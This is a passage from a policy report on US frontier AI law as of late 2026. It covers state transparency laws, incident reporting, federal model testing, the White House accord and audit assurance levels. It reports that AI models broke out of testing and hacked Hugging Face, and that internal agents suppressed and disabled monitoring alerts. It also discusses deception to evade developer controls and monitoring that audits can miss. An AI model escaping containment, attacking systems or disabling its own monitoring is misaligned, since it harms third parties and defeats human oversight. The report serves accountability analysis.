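CSIS concluded that in practice only OpenAI and xAI would meet these thresholds. That list may be incomplete, because none of the three laws requires developers to publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether the law's definitions still fit the most advanced AI. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers.

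### What developers must publish

The three laws deal only with catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

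A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company tests for, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it secures model weights, and how it handles risks from using models internally. The laws set no maximum level of risk, so each company decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to require safeguards.

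The developer must then comply with its published framework and can be penalized for breaking it. It can still loosen the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report contains little beyond the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model.

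Developers don't need a transparency report for a model that only their own staff use. Instead, large developers must send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and officials must keep these summaries confidential. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so officials may receive some of the most important information without the public seeing it.

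The acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the full versions for five years.

Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contact people, and to pay a share of what the law costs to administer. Operating a frontier model in either state without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, can also write further rules on what developers must report or publish. The office is the closest thing to a standing supervisor in the three states, but it cannot block a model because of the model's risks.

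### Which incidents developers must report

All three laws use the same list of "critical safety incidents":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

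A model that breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company without hurting anyone can realistically meet the definition only through its deception clause. California's law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which became public because OpenAI chose to disclose it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lowering the compute threshold would bring more models under the law but would not close this gap in the definition. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

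A later case is closer to what the deception clause covers. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A developer must report such behaviour only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

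A developer in California has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. The Illinois figure comes from the enacted text, although CSIS gives 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

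### Protection for whistleblowers

California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if those employees' job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a concealed incident has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

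Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on what has happened, and inform directors every quarter. If a California employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

An early version of New York's act also protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed that section. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity because protecting whistleblowers costs little and they often give the earliest warning.

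### Penalties and start dates

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
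| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's cap for a company of that size is 3%. Penalties for several violations would add up, but a public court case is probably the stronger deterrent.

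### How audits dropped out of two laws and into a third

SB 53 had no audit requirement when Wiener introduced it. Legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill required an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety protocol, with a published summary. CSIS reports that this provision met fierce opposition and was not in the text Hochul signed. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed it among the act's duties in December. The amended act contains no audit duty.

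California and New York now require large developers only to describe how they use third parties and to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could meet the second requirement by saying so. California's 2026 laws on evaluators and auditors did not change that. The EU's code of practice goes a little further by requiring signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions.

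Illinois made the audit compulsory. State representative Daniel Didech had already included third-party audits in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also covered chatbots and children. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed with broad support from both parties. The companies' support may explain why the audit stayed in the bill after industry had helped to defeat it in other states. The delay until 2028 probably also made it easier to accept. Michigan's bill, another that CSIS examined, also requires an audit but is far from passing.

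### What an Illinois auditor checks and may see

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the law does not require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The auditor would still see how the developer says it identifies and responds to such incidents, because the framework must describe this.

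To keep audits independent, the act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The act does not define "financial interest" or limit how many years a developer can use the same auditor, and the developer chooses whom to hire, so auditors are still under pressure to stay on good terms with the companies.

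The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test a model or question staff. The materials may be enough for most of the audit, since its task is to check compliance, but it is hard to judge from documents alone whether a safeguard works.

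The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess its internal controls, and disclose the methods used and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but even then the developer may withhold passages on the same grounds as in its public documents, so the officials who would have to act on a finding might not see it.

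### Enforcement so far

Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cyber risk. The group argued that OpenAI had promised extra measures at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

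OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, which in its view required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with the ability to act autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified it before release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

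The dispute exposes a weakness in the law, which gives developers a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework cannot use it as a defense. But a court would first have to decide what the framework requires, and vague wording helps the company that wrote it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but public accounts up to early December 2026 include no penalty or court case under SB 53 over the model.

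By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in response to the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

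Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth first, and one of 80 known incidents. He wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from practices he considers risky. He also seeks $2,500 per violation, monitoring systems and secure testing environments (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

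News reports describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, both under general state law, and none under SB 53. Bonta can bring these claims because SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place. They also don't depend on SB 53's compute threshold or its narrow definition of an incident. At $2,500 per violation, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, and a court that counted each misled user as a violation would quickly pass that number.

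California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Suing OpenAI is therefore stronger evidence of the state's willingness to enforce than suing a minor company would be.

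SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so nobody outside the state government can say how many developers have filed. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymised summary of the incident reports for the legislature and governor, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

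The Trump administration wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, replacing them with a federal rule that states cannot contradict. Its allies in Congress first tried to include a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in a large package of the president's priorities, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That month, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding and proposed that the Federal Communications Commission review whether state rules interfered with its work.

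President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it set out possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Because there is no federal statute on frontier models for state laws to contradict, the task force would have to rely largely on constitutional arguments, such as that a state law burdens interstate trade.

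The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back AI legislation. The order had less effect on the laws in this section. Hochul signed New York's final text three months after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law three months after that. In November 2026, California was still implementing SB 53, the one frontier law already in force. The task force may have made other states more cautious, but it had not displaced SB 53.

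In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a federal AI law that would regulate lightly and preempt "cumbersome state AI laws", including future ones. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would also override other state laws, but would adopt much of what California, New York and Illinois require. Developers would report on safety measures and incidents to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, and CAISI would license private organisations to audit them. By autumn Congress had not acted, and Bonta and attorneys general from both parties were urging it to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately.

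### One federal rule or several state ones

Developers release the same model in all fifty states, but under separate state laws they face different reporting deadlines, separate filings and fees in New York and Illinois, and possibly fifty sets of definitions if other states pass their own laws. CSIS accepts that a federal law could reduce these costs and help with the national security risks of AI misuse. A state is also less able than the federal government to respond to a cyberattack or biological threat that crosses its borders.

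However, the three acts share their main definitions almost word for word, which reduces the burden of complying with all three. Officials in each state can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's own, although Illinois officials can do so only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. New York still requires copies of the reports.

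Supporters of state laws argue that states can try out rules before Congress imposes them nationwide. CSIS bases this argument on the fact that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones became law and influenced the federal draft. Ziosi and co-authors, some of whom have since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or Coefficient Giving, regard SB 53 as a way to "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, officials check it, and the results inform later policy. The co-authors also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

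The three laws are so similar that comparing them will teach states little. All three use a threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, so if that is the wrong threshold, no state will learn it from the others. The useful differences are the reporting deadlines, New York's lack of whistleblower protection and, above all, the Illinois audit. Companies that hire an auditor for Illinois will publish the result on their websites, where officials everywhere can read it, so the audit could have national effects without a federal law.

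Much therefore depends on what a federal law would put in place of the state rules. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would extend audits to the whole country, while a law based on the White House recommendations could abolish them before any had taken place. California's first incident summary is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. The first compulsory audits cannot start before 2028, so if Congress passes a federal law in 2027, it will have no Illinois audit reports to draw on.

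## Federal testing of models by agreement in the United States

Federal scientists test models from most of the leading American companies before release. No statute requires companies to submit models, so the tests are done under agreements between five developers and CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 an executive order added a second process, which security agencies run largely in secret.

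### From safety institute to standards centre

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, set it up in November 2023 after an order from President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and its agreements remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's order.

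In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Nearly everything known about its testing dates from its time as CAISI.

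The centre has no founding statute, so a commerce secretary can rename or redirect it at will. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What CAISI tests

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the companies named.

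By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. Public models refuse many requests for help with an attack, so testing them measures refusals as much as abilities. Without the safeguards, evaluators can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

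This access is deep for a body that has no power to demand it. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI's methods may also lag behind the models. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

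### Money and leadership

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 financial year, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A loan of another $10 million, spread over two years, brought CAISI's funds for the year to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimated that even a limited centre, doing basic evaluations and standards, would need $26 million a year, and Obernolte told FedScoop that the figure was probably close to $100 million. The UK's equivalent has about eight times CAISI's regular budget, according to AP.

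CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to the company, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The head of NIST has run the centre since. In November two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff now had to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the arrangement might bring the centre more influence and money.

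### What it has published

CAISI's recently published assessments include reports on two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI needed no agreement to test them because their weights are public. The agreements matter for closed American models, for which little more than the total number of assessments is public.

CAISI stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 after National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to do so while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of the three agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page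 was missing within a week. At the end of June, Republican Senator Ted Budd argued in a text from his office (2026) that open findings benefit later researchers.

By November the centre had not resumed its reports on how particular models performed, but it still issues guidance, so AP's description of it as having stopped publishing its research is slightly too broad. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. The centre has also written practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

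### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry objected, and the final text cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

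The order applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines only by their cyber capabilities. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark and set the level at which a model counts as covered, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets it. Unlike a compute threshold, this approach can cover a dangerous model that was trained with little compute. However, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer also cannot work out alone whether its model is covered.

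The lead agencies are the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. The Journal reported that some officials complained the new group would duplicate CAISI's existing work.

These agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. Early release is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

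Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to those trusted partners, although many news reports describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to some banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could start no earlier than 1 September and would end on 1 October. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still meet the framework's terms.

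The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. The government could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. A third clause makes the order unenforceable in court, so a company could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

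The Congressional Research Service found that, under this design, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and a short review may miss risks. The order also provides no new money. Federal systems that hold details of the strongest models would be targets for attackers.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month by then. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Neither White House office is among the lead agencies in the order.

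On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), however, OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and expected a broad release within weeks. It added that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

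Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information reported. Two weeks earlier, the export-control directive had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. The episode shows that a leading developer will accept a delay when the White House asks. Officials published no findings and cited only general security concerns, so the episode is not evidence that testing found a particular danger in GPT-5.6.

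### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the framework on time. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of withheld records, which lists it as a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework and said they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies outside the briefing would not opt in to a framework they knew so little about.

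One use of the process is public because OpenAI disclosed it. In September Altman said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or say whether it took place.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption*. In September it narrowed its request to four groups of records: the framework, the terms on which companies join the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government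 replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal deliberations. There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark classified, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train models to score well below the threshold. There is much less apparent reason to keep the programme's legal authority secret. The deliberations exemption also looks weak, because the document was finished and officials had explained its contents to companies, though a judge may disagree.

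### Does voluntary testing work?

The best evidence for testing by agreement is that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with no legal power to compel any of them. The EU's AI Office has the power to evaluate models, but no evaluation by it is publicly known. Companies have practical reasons to cooperate, because the people testing their models have access to classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which no private evaluator can easily offer. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said such tests help to show whether the company's systems work as intended, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Under the June order, a company that takes part also gets a say in choosing its first customers.

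Fear may be as important. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Neither the agreements nor the order gives the government any power to act against a company that refuses. But the government has other tools, and had already used them on Anthropic. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". Such pressure can get a company to take part, but it depends on officials' goodwill towards that company, and a developer cannot know in advance what will satisfy them.

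Outsiders know which five companies have agreements with CAISI and roughly how many tests it had done by May, but not which models it tested, what it found, or whether a developer changed anything as a result. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", but it has not published an example from the 2026 agreements. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody should have to rely on trust in institutions instead of verifiable evidence when it comes to powerful AI.

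Timing also limits what these reviews can do, because a review shortly before release cannot prevent an accident during the developer's own earlier testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The order lets developers consult officials about unfinished models but does not require it. Voluntary testing has helped the government learn about models. It is still unclear whether the testing makes them safer, and the administration holds the records that would help answer that question.

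### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace some of these voluntary arrangements with legal requirements. Obernolte and Trahan released the most developed one, the FRONTIER Act, in July, after a discussion draft in June. Like the draft, it calls for audits by private organisations, which a new under secretary of commerce would license. Its requirements would depend on a developer's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that disobeyed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

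Two attempts to pass AI bills by unanimous consent failed in the Senate in September. This procedure lets senators pass a bill without debate if no one objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, sought consent for a bill that would require advanced models to have an emergency off switch controlled by the companies. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the rule was so open-ended that it could cover search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September one senator's objection blocked a different bill, which would have made safety reviews mandatory.

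Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill. It would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the negotiators also discussed giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

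The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so Illinois could keep its audits if they proved stricter. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build its next models with little human involvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation to help write such bills.

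Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The president, who said in September that existing powers were adequate, could also veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

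Money for CAISI may be easier to agree on, since Trump's science adviser supports giving it more resources. But in late November Congress was deadlocked over the whole federal budget, with funding due to run out on 11 December. The Senate Democrats' lead negotiator on spending wants a stopgap into early 2027 so that the new majority can shape the full-year budget, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). A stopgap normally continues the previous year's amounts, which would fund CAISI at a rate of about $10 million a year.

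## The White House accord and what outside reviewers can see

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, one senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. In the accord, the six companies promise to check their own safety controls and to let an outsider check them too. The value of these promises depends on what an outsider can find out. There is some evidence on this from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has spent much of 2026 reviewing Anthropic's safety claims.

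### What the six companies promised

Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) signed the accord for the companies they run. Greg Brockman signed as OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord and CAISI's testing agreements, both voluntary, cover different sets of companies, since Microsoft has a testing agreement and Meta has no known one.

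The accord has four layers, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text of each:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not hack other systems.
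2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The third layer sets a low bar because the company itself decides what "as intended" means. If a company designs its monitoring to cover a tenth of what its internal AI agents do, and the monitoring reliably covers that tenth, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended.

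Nobody can enforce the accord, because it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and contains no penalty. It names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text leaves room for Congress to act later, with the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), reads it as a step away from June's executive order, which had provided for government review of the models.

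A company that breaks its promise could still be sued. California's suit against OpenAI alleges, among other things, that the company misled the public about its safety practices, and a signatory that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor would risk a similar claim.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

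The auditors are therefore due to start a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts in early January will be able to check the company only against its own framework or a standard the auditor chooses. The White House statement also specified no consequence for missing a date.

Anthropic has gone furthest in naming its reviewers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The 3 December announcement named no auditor for any company.

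### How far an audit can reach

The accord does not specify how thorough an outside assessment must be. A few weeks of prompting a finished model and a year of work inside the company would both satisfy its wording, but they would support very different conclusions.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for this in January. They use "audit" more broadly than most, to cover both checking a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against standards, using non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels express how far a reader can rely on the result:

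| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; rules that staff ignore | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
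| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The authors call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January they thought only level 1 was achievable straight away and expected level 2 by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

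At levels 1 and 2 the auditor assumes that the company is not lying, so only levels 3 and 4 are designed to catch a company that is hiding something. At level 1 the auditor relies heavily on what staff say. At level 2 the auditor reruns some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers use, but still trusts that the areas sampled are typical. Level 4 borrows from arms control and, according to the paper, may one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

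An audit's findings can also be accurate for the systems examined but misleading about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor may clear the flagship product while the company runs a more dangerous model internally. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit, or secure its public service but leave its model weights poorly protected. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed it.

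### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several. Brundage and colleagues count one of METR's early reviews among the first level 1 audits.

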